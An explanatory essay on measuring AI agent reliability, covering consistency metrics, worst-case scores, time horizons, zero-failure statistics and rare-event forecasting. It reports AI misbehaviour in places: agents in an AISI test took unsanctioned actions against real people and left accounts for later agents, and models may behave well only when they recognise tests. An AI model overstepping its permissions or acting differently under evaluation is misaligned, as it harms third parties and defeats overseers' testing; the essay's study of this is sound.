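Suppose two agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser) both solve 90% of tasks on average. The first has a 90% chance on every task, so its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The second always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, so its pass^8 is 90%. The first agent scores higher on pass@8, because it will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts at any task, while the second stays at 90%.

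These two agents are the extremes. For any agent with average performance *a*, pass^*k* lies between *a*ᵏ and *a*, so a high enough average guarantees some consistency. An agent that averages 99% has a pass^8 of at least 92%, however its failures are distributed. Guaranteeing a pass^8 of 90% requires an average of 98.7%. At an average of 90%, pass^8 could be anywhere from 43% to 90%, and repeated runs are needed to find the actual value.

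Squaring an agent's observed success rate overestimates pass^2 on average, because it counts some of the luck in a small sample as consistency. If an agent succeeds in four out of five runs of a task, squaring 0.8 gives 64%. But only six of the ten possible pairs of runs consist of two successes, so the better estimate is 60%.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* examines whether newer models have become more reliable as well as more accurate. The Princeton University researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, came out in spring 2024, and the newest, such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in spring 2026.

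The models worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. From τ-bench, the researchers used 26 airline tasks, such as changing a booking, and left out 24 others in which earlier work had found errors. They ran every task five times and calculated twelve measures, grouped into four dimensions:

- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs succeed or fail alike, take similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
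- **Robustness** is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when the researchers reword the instructions, change the format of the data or make some of its tools fail.
- **Predictability** is how well the agent's own confidence, which it states from 0 to 100 after finishing, matches its results.
- **Safety** is how often the agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm the violations could do.

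For a task on which a share *p* of the runs succeed, the outcome consistency is

(2*p* − 1)².

Outcome consistency is 1 if all the runs of a task end the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so the measure alone does not indicate skill. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds 17% of the time but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with an accuracy of 71% scores 0.71.

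The formula above corrects the one in the preprint, which scored a task zero unless all five runs had the same result, so its average was the share of tasks with a unanimous result. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75% across models. At the low end, an agent's five runs had differing results on most tasks.

### How far each measure rose with accuracy

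The researchers conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. The table compares the five least accurate agents in the tracker with the five most accurate, with scores averaged over both benchmarks. The last column shows how much of the less accurate group's gap to a perfect score the more accurate group had closed, to the nearest 5%.

| Measure | Five least accurate | Five most accurate | Shortfall closed |
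|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% | 65% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 | 45% |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 | 20% |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 | 55% |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 | 55% |
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.98 | 85% |

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It rose by 0.12 while accuracy rose by 44 percentage points, but the two numbers are hard to compare because robustness started at 0.90 and could rise by at most 0.10. Safety closed a larger share of its gap to a perfect score than accuracy did, and only consistency improved much less by that measure.

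The rise in predictability is less impressive than it looks, because a large rise can come from accuracy alone, even if the agent's confidence is no lower on the tasks it fails. The tracker measures predictability with the Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always reported 90% confidence would score about 0.45 at 33% accuracy and about 0.8 at 77%.

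The AUC, which here measures how well the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, avoids this problem. It rose only from 0.60 to 0.67 between the two groups, where random guessing would score 0.50. On GAIA, the study found no clear improvement in newer models, and some of the latest did worse. Newer models have become better at stating their overall success rate without becoming much better at identifying their own failures.

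### What a second run would show

Outcome consistency is easier to interpret when converted to the chance that two runs of the same task end differently. With five runs per task, that chance is 0.625 × (1 − outcome consistency). Outcome consistency averages 0.71 for the five least accurate agents and 0.81 for the five most accurate, so two runs end differently on about 18% of tasks for the first group and 12% for the second.

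If the more accurate agents had the same 77% chance of success on every task, the results of two runs would differ on 36% of tasks. The actual figure is a third of that. Whether these agents succeed therefore depends mostly on the task, though chance still plays a considerable part. This makes them more like the patchy invoice reader than the even one.

Combining these figures with accuracy gives the chance that a result will repeat.

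| If the first run | Second run ends the same way, five least accurate | Second run ends the same way, five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 72% | 92% |
| Failed | 87% | 75% |

A success by one of the more accurate agents is much better evidence that it will succeed at the same task again than a success by a less accurate agent. Skill did bring consistency in this sense. But a failure by a more accurate agent is weaker evidence that the task is beyond it, because a quarter of such failures are followed by a success on the next attempt. If a user tries each task once and lists the failures as tasks the agent can't do, the list will be shorter for a better agent, but a larger share of it will be wrong.

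These comparisons are between agents of different sizes and makers, so they do not show what happens when a developer improves a particular model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. Princeton University also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

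The test conditions also differed slightly between models. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models don't allow this, so the researchers ran them with their makers' default settings, which may explain some of the variation in the newer models. The researchers warn that testing the other models at zero may overstate how reliable those models would be in ordinary use.

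Both groups still lost accuracy when GPT-4o rewrote the tasks in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. The more accurate group kept 89% of its accuracy, and the less accurate group kept 85%. Rewording hurt most models more than failing tools did. On τ-bench, rewording had little effect on most of the leading models, perhaps because an airline agent has only a few possible actions. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different web search.

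### Whether reliability still matters at high accuracy

Higher average performance limits how inconsistent a model can be, even when its accuracy is well short of perfect. Two runs can disagree on at most 2*a*(1 − *a*) of tasks, where *a* is the average performance. That is 50% of tasks at an average of 50%, 18% at 90% and 2% at 99%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* addresses the objection that reliability needs no separate measure because a model that never fails is also perfectly consistent. It replies that this holds only at the limit of perfect accuracy, and that today's agents are far from it on realistic tasks. For consistency, this reply goes too far, because accuracy already limits inconsistency at lower levels.

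The reply is stronger for the severity of failures and for robustness to poor wording. An agent that fails 1% of the time has the same average performance whether its failures misname a folder or delete a database. A high score on clearly worded tasks also doesn't guarantee a high score on badly worded ones.

The accuracy an agent needs depends on the stakes. Rabanser and colleagues think that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting must succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time for unpredictable failures to stop mattering. They acknowledge they could be wrong, since overall reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising in a straight line. But they doubt it will, because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. This is a forecast, as the study has no data on success rates that high.

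Consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time is consistent but of little use. When a person reviews the output, an inconsistent suggestion may waste only a little of their time.

### The worst run and the worst fifth

An average over runs can hide an occasional severe failure. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports two measures of worst-case performance, the minimum score across runs and the mean score of the worst fifth of runs, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk.

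Agents in the test had to download trade records page by page from a simulated service, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the rest. The service sometimes returned errors or repeated rows. Eight models each did five such tasks ten times, with a different random seed each time so that the records and faults varied. The score, F₁, is 1 if the agent submits exactly the right records and falls as it leaves some out or adds wrong ones. Two of the models had almost the same average score.

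| Model | Mean | Mean of worst fifth | Worst run | Runs scoring at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.720 | 0.00 | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.799 | 0.787 | 60% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was never far from correct, while GPT-5 was more often nearly perfect but sometimes failed completely. Zhang and colleagues conclude that worst-case performance follows neither a model's size nor its average performance. But Claude Fable 5, the most accurate model with a mean of 0.974, also had the highest minimum, 0.824.

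A single run could account for the whole difference between GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in both worst-case measures. The worst fifth of 50 runs is ten runs. If one of GPT-5's ten scored zero, the other nine averaged 0.80, the same as Haiku's worst ten. GPT-5's published figures are consistent with at most two zeros.

The minimum also depends on the number of runs, since another run can lower it but never raise it. A complete failure that happens on average once in 50 runs has a 64% chance of appearing in a test of 50 runs but only an 18% chance in a test of ten. Comparing minimums is therefore fair only if every model had the same number of runs. The mean of the worst fifth of runs is less sensitive to one bad run, but it depends on the mix of tasks. If a fifth of the runs come from one very hard task, the mean may reflect little besides performance on that task.

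Both measures also depend on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. In the benchmark's original version, the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result itself. Zhang and colleagues ran seven models with this scaffold on one task, and all seven submitted identical records and scored 1. When the models had to do this work themselves, their average scores ranged from 0 to 1. A scaffold can make an inconsistent model dependable on a particular task, and a customer who buys the whole product may never see the model's worst runs.

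The scoring method matters just as much. The benchmark's original scorer checked whether a submission was well formed, not whether its contents were true. It gave a set of invented records a score of 0.987, the same as the correct set. A model could therefore have scored very well even on its worst run without retrieving a single correct record.

Inconsistency can have a simple cause. In 30 further runs of the task with duplicates, GPT-4o succeeded 14 times. It often requested page 0, which did not exist. It eventually tried a different page number in all 14 successes and in none of the 16 failures. The cause isn't visible in the average success rate of 47%, but a developer who looked at the runs could fix the problem with one line of instructions or a change to the scaffold.

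### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, provides a second kind of evidence. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

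On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, tested in 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Its 50% figure is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Both horizons come from the same curve. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* the 50% horizon, METR's estimate of the chance of success has the form

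1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β measures how steeply success falls with length. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β). If β stays the same, both horizons grow by the same factor, and the difference between them in hours grows with them.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon is about 11 times the 80% one. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, the ratio would be only about three, and Opus 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. One would expect the larger ratio if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for the agent, so that it fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some long ones.

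People who expect skill to bring reliability can point out that the 80% horizon has also grown quickly. It was about seven times as long for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.5, though the comparison is inexact because METR revised its tasks in between. On a 27-minute task, the curve for Mythos Preview gives a success rate of up to 95%, compared with 80% for Opus 4.5. Reliability has clearly improved for someone whose tasks stay the same length.

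The gap persists because people also give better agents longer tasks. Someone who gives Mythos Preview a 16-hour task because it can sometimes complete one should expect it to fail up to about half the time. The difference between the two horizons grew from about four hours to at least 13. The ratio between them was 11 and is now at least five. It may have narrowed, but this is uncertain because the figure for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is a lower bound.

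The horizon is much shorter for users who need a success rate above 80%. Extending the same curves to 99% success gives about seven seconds for Opus 4.5 and at most four minutes for Mythos Preview. These figures are rough because they depend on the shape of the curve far from where it fits best, and a few flawed tasks could change them greatly. But they show why a 50% horizon is a poor guide to unsupervised work.

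Neither horizon measures consistency in the sense of pass^*k*. An agent that succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks may solve the same 80% every time, or it may have an 80% chance of solving each one. METR's horizons are averages over tasks of similar length, so telling these cases apart would require results from repeated runs on each task.

### Errors on easy questions

Consistency can also mean that a system able to answer hard questions never fails easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that the LLMs of the time did not meet this standard (*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, *Nature*, 2024). They compared successive models in three families (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM models) on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information.

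Larger models, and those trained to follow instructions, answered more questions correctly. They also did better on questions people find easy than on hard ones. But even the strongest models made mistakes on easy questions, so there was no level of difficulty below which users could trust the models to be right.

The newer models were also less likely to avoid a question, for instance by replying "I don't know". Suppose an old model answers 40% of questions correctly, gets 20% wrong and avoids 40%, while a new model answers 65% correctly, gets 35% wrong and avoids none. The new model's accuracy is much higher, but 35% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 33% for the old model. A user who acts on every answer will make 35 mistakes per 100 questions with the new model, compared with 20 with the old one.

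The models in that study are now several generations old, so their particular errors are weak evidence about current systems. The Princeton study is a partial update. On GAIA, which sorts its questions into three levels by the number of steps they need, all 15 models were less accurate at the harder levels. Some models became more consistent across runs on harder questions, probably because they failed them every time, while others became less consistent.

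The study tested whether a user could filter out failures by keeping only the results an agent was most confident about, though it did not measure how often models decline to answer. On GAIA, this filtering modestly raised most models' accuracy. On τ-bench, it did better than keeping results at random only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. All the models, including the most accurate, were overconfident on the airline tasks, so a customer service team could not have relied on the agents to pass their likely mistakes to a person.

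## What a record without failures shows about rare ones

If an agent cannot point out its own likely mistakes, its users have to judge it by its record, which may contain no failures on a narrow kind of task. A longer record without failures can support a claim of a lower failure rate.

### The rule of three

The clean-record formula gives the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p*, which is the rate at which *n* clean trials in a row would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

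(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. 300 clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, or who had not yet had a disaster themselves. The paper gave the rule for series of more than 30 patients. The approximation is rougher for short records. After 10 clean trials, it gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact equation gives 26%.

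A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. An evaluator who sees one failure in 300 trials would need about 174 more trials without a failure to support the same 1% bound.

The rule also assumes that nobody chose the system because its record was clean. If a buyer runs 300 trials on each of 100 systems that all fail 1% of the time, about five systems will finish without a failure. Whichever of those five the buyer picks will still fail 1% of the time.

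### How the prior changes the estimate

The 95% in the rule of three is not the probability that a particular system's failure rate is below the bound. To work out that probability, one needs a prior, meaning a belief about the rate before the trials, and Bayes' theorem to update it. A common choice is the beta distribution, whose two parameters, *a* and *b*, act like earlier evidence of *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials. After *n* clean trials, the expected failure rate is

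*a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, use a medical example to show how much the prior matters. Radiologists know that an old contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The first two priors in the table are standard choices for someone who claims to know nothing about the risk. The third is for someone who expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%.

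| Prior | *a* | *b* | Expected risk after 167 clean cases | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 0.59% | 1.8% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30% | 1.1% |
| Informed by the old agent | 0.042 | 27.96 | 0.022% | 0.11% |

The uniform prior gives nearly the same limit as the rule of three, but it treats a risk above 50% as just as likely as one below, which no radiologist would believe. The informed prior gives an expected risk 27 times lower, in large part because it puts most of its weight very close to zero, so even a short record without failures pulls the estimate down. A prior with the same average but much firmer evidence behind it, equivalent to 5,000 earlier patients, would still give an expected risk of 0.145%.

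AI users face the same difficulty. Someone who starts out thinking that a system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 uses or 1 in 10,000 will be only 54% sure of the lower rate after 200 uses without a failure, but 94% sure after 3,000.

An upper bound can also mislead when people treat it as a cautious best guess. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% for the false-positive rate, and using that figure as the actual rate gives the baby a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Winkler and colleagues instead used their expected rate, which drew on what medical experts knew about the test, and got 5.3%. The more pessimistic false-positive rate made the illness look less likely. Similarly, if an AI monitor has never raised a false alarm,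 assuming the worst about its false-alarm rate could make people too quick to dismiss its first alarm.

### Trials that count for less

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they contain the same mix of cases as real use, that the system does not change, and that somebody would notice a failure. The table shows how the bound from 3,000 trials without a failure rises when one of these assumptions is false.

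| Circumstance | Trials that count | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| The trials are 300 tasks run ten times each, and a task always ends the same way | 300 | 1% |
| Only 1% of the trials are of the kind this user has | 30 | 10% |
| The developer replaced the model after trial 2,900 | 100 | 3% |
| The checker notices only half of all failures | 1,500 | 0.2% |
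| The model recognises 90% of the trials as tests and behaves well in those | 300 | 1% |

The second row roughly describes today's better agents, whose results depend mostly on the task. Running the same tasks again lengthens an agent's record but adds little evidence about how it will do on new tasks.

The third row applies to an import clerk whose colleagues handle mostly domestic invoices. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

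Trials run before an update may still provide some evidence about the new version, since it may share most of its behaviour with the old one. But users who count those trials are relying on that similarity. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make a program. The only remedy they saw was to run the repaired program for a long time without failures.

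Poor checking can make a record look much better than it is. Paid testers of Claude Code refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If a reviewer noticed only 13.6% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about seven times the one given by the rule of three.

A model that recognises tests poses a different problem, which more tests of the same kind cannot solve. If the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, and every test is detectable, then a million clean trials put no bound on its failure rate in real use. Tests could also overstate the failure rate, because a model that believes a realistic scenario is fictional might do things in it that it would avoid if it believed the consequences were real.

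### Limits of reliability testing

Engineers faced these limits long before LLMs. Civil aviation requires some systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. It is hard to show that a system meets this target, but Littlewood and Strigini defend it as reasonable because it still implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

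In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures, so engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure would still give only a crude estimate of the rate.

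Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a probability of

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

of running for another *t* hours without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion clean hours, it must already have run for a billion. An observer who will test for only 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median of a million has to believe in roughly that median before the test begins.

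Repairing faults found during the test doesn't solve the problem. Testers usually meet the frequent faults first, so each new fault tends to take longer to find and repairing it tends to improve reliability less. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

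Having two systems check each other also helps less than one might hope. If each fails once in 1,000 tasks and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But if 1% of tasks are hard, and each system fails on 10% of those and never on the rest, each still fails once in 1,000 tasks, yet they fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs did better in combination than alone, but by much less than independence would imply.

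The same limit applies, less severely, to self-driving cars. In the United States, human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars caused deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

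### What has changed since

Some of these durations have shortened. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and found that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible. Other doubts then became more important, such as whether the simulation was faithful and whether the software checking the results was correct. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The safety system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times less often than its predecessor at Sizewell B.

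They also wrote that they had set no universal limit on how low a failure rate testing can support, although many people had cited them as setting one at one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. They call the idea of one limit for all systems absurd. How much an evaluator can claim, and with how much confidence, depends on the system and on the money available for testing.

Butler and Finelli described an exception to their million-year figure. A system that acts once a day and takes a tenth of a second to test could meet their target after about 16 months of testing. They thought few real-time systems would qualify, but some uses of AI come closer. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel, so if each trial is short, it may be able to afford three million of them, enough to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million. But judging the answers reliably could cost far more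 than producing them.

For cars, the time depends on the size of the fleet. A fleet of 10,000 cars instead of 100 would drive the 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks. Most companies could only assemble such a fleet by putting the cars into service, so the public would be exposed to the risk before the cars were shown to be safe.

### Forecasting failures beyond the test

A record without failures doesn't show whether the system was far from failing on each question or succeeded by luck. Researchers can learn more from the same number of questions by measuring how close each one came to producing a failure.

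Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that if a behaviour is much rarer than one in *n*, its observed rate in a sample of *n* inputs is almost always zero, whether its true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They studied a narrow case, the probability that a language model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is one particular token.

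In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues extended the idea to whole answers and to far more queries. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models. Their method has five steps.

1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. For each query, measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can do this by sampling many answers, or by reading the model's own probability for a particular answer.
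3. Rank the queries and keep the ten with the highest probabilities.
4. Fit a curve that relates each of these probabilities to how rare such a query is in the sample.
5. Extend the curve to the much rarer queries that will appear in a larger deployment.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds, then for large *n* the method assumes that

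−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *c* and *k* are constants that the researchers estimate from the top ten queries.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, as the number of queries grows tenfold. On the curve, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. One query in 100,000 should therefore have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or about 2%. A tester who drew 1,000 queries at random from the same population and asked each one once would probably have seen no failure.

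The researchers use this curve to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a deployment, the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold, and the chance of at least one bad answer. That chance can be large even if every query is fairly safe. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

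In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues forecast whether models would give information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In another experiment, they forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or similarly misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions. System prompts are the standing instructions that developers give a model. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the queries on the same transformed scale. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

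| Forecast | Method using the top ten | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, dangerous information | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The method clearly beats the simpler one, underestimating the highest probability 34% of the time rather than 72%. But its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The researchers also report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. A developer who makes a single forecast can't know which group it belongs to.

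The method did better with a larger test set. With 900 queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous information came within a factor of ten. If none of the 900 queries produced a failure, the rule of three would give only an upper bound of about 300 failures in 90,000.

Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to read from the model. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and looked for any answer containing a key term. The average error in the highest probability fell to 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were correct in 75% of cases about whether some query would succeed more than half the time. The test required at least a million answers, though the researchers suggest ways to reduce that number, such as dropping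 clearly safe queries.

The forecasts also depend on conditions that real deployments may not meet. The test queries must come from the same distribution as the later ones, but attackers adapt to a model and ordinary users find new uses for it. Each curve is based on only ten queries, so an unusual sample can distort it. A kind of query missing from the sample cannot affect the curve at all. If one query in 50,000 belongs to a kind that always causes a failure, a sample of 900 has a 98% chance of containing none. The longest forecasts covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. The researchers expect the method to work for billions of queries, but they could not check this.

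*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses part of the problem by estimating each query's risk and using the results to predict the highest risk in a new set. If a share *s* of queries exceeds some level of risk, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The researchers tested this on 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, using 30% of the total to predict the rest. The new set was only a little over twice the size of the old one, so this was a much shorter extrapolation than Jones and colleagues attempted.

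*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) returns to single tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. A one-in-a-million event might be split into six stages, with one in ten of the remaining cases passing each stage, and a modest sample is enough to estimate each stage's pass rate. The paper also proposes a new way to score such estimates, because underestimates can hide a real danger and overestimates can waste an auditor's time.

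### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an unusually complete count of failures in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm.

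Since AISI reviewed every run, one can calculate what a smaller review would have missed. A reviewer who read 10 of the 122 runs, chosen at random, would see none of the 10 problem runs with a probability of

(112/122) × (111/121) × … × (103/113) ≈ 0.41.

Even a reviewer who recognised every unsanctioned action would have a 41% chance of reporting a clean record. The reviewer would have to read 31 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one with a problem. A review of 10 runs would miss a problem confined to a single run 92% of the time.

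The count also shows that a few clean runs are weak evidence that a model is safer. Nine of the problem runs came from the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one from the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no problem runs, but they shared only 44 runs, or about nine each. For any one of them, nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, which is higher than the 21% observed for Mythos 5.

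The misbehaviour rate of 10 in 122, or 8%, applies to the test conditions, not to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve it within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to avoid acting against real people. AISI says this combination of conditions does not reflect how developers offer the models to the public, and that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

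The runs were not independent either. One agent left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so one failure made others more likely. A margin of error around the 8% that treats the runs as independent would be too narrow.

It is also unclear whether the agents thought they were in a test. AISI describes its evidence as mixed. If they took the targets to be fictional, the same models might behave better when they know that the people are real, but there is no such reassurance if they already knew the targets were real.

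AISI discovered the problem because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and only then reviewed the full set of runs. It is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.
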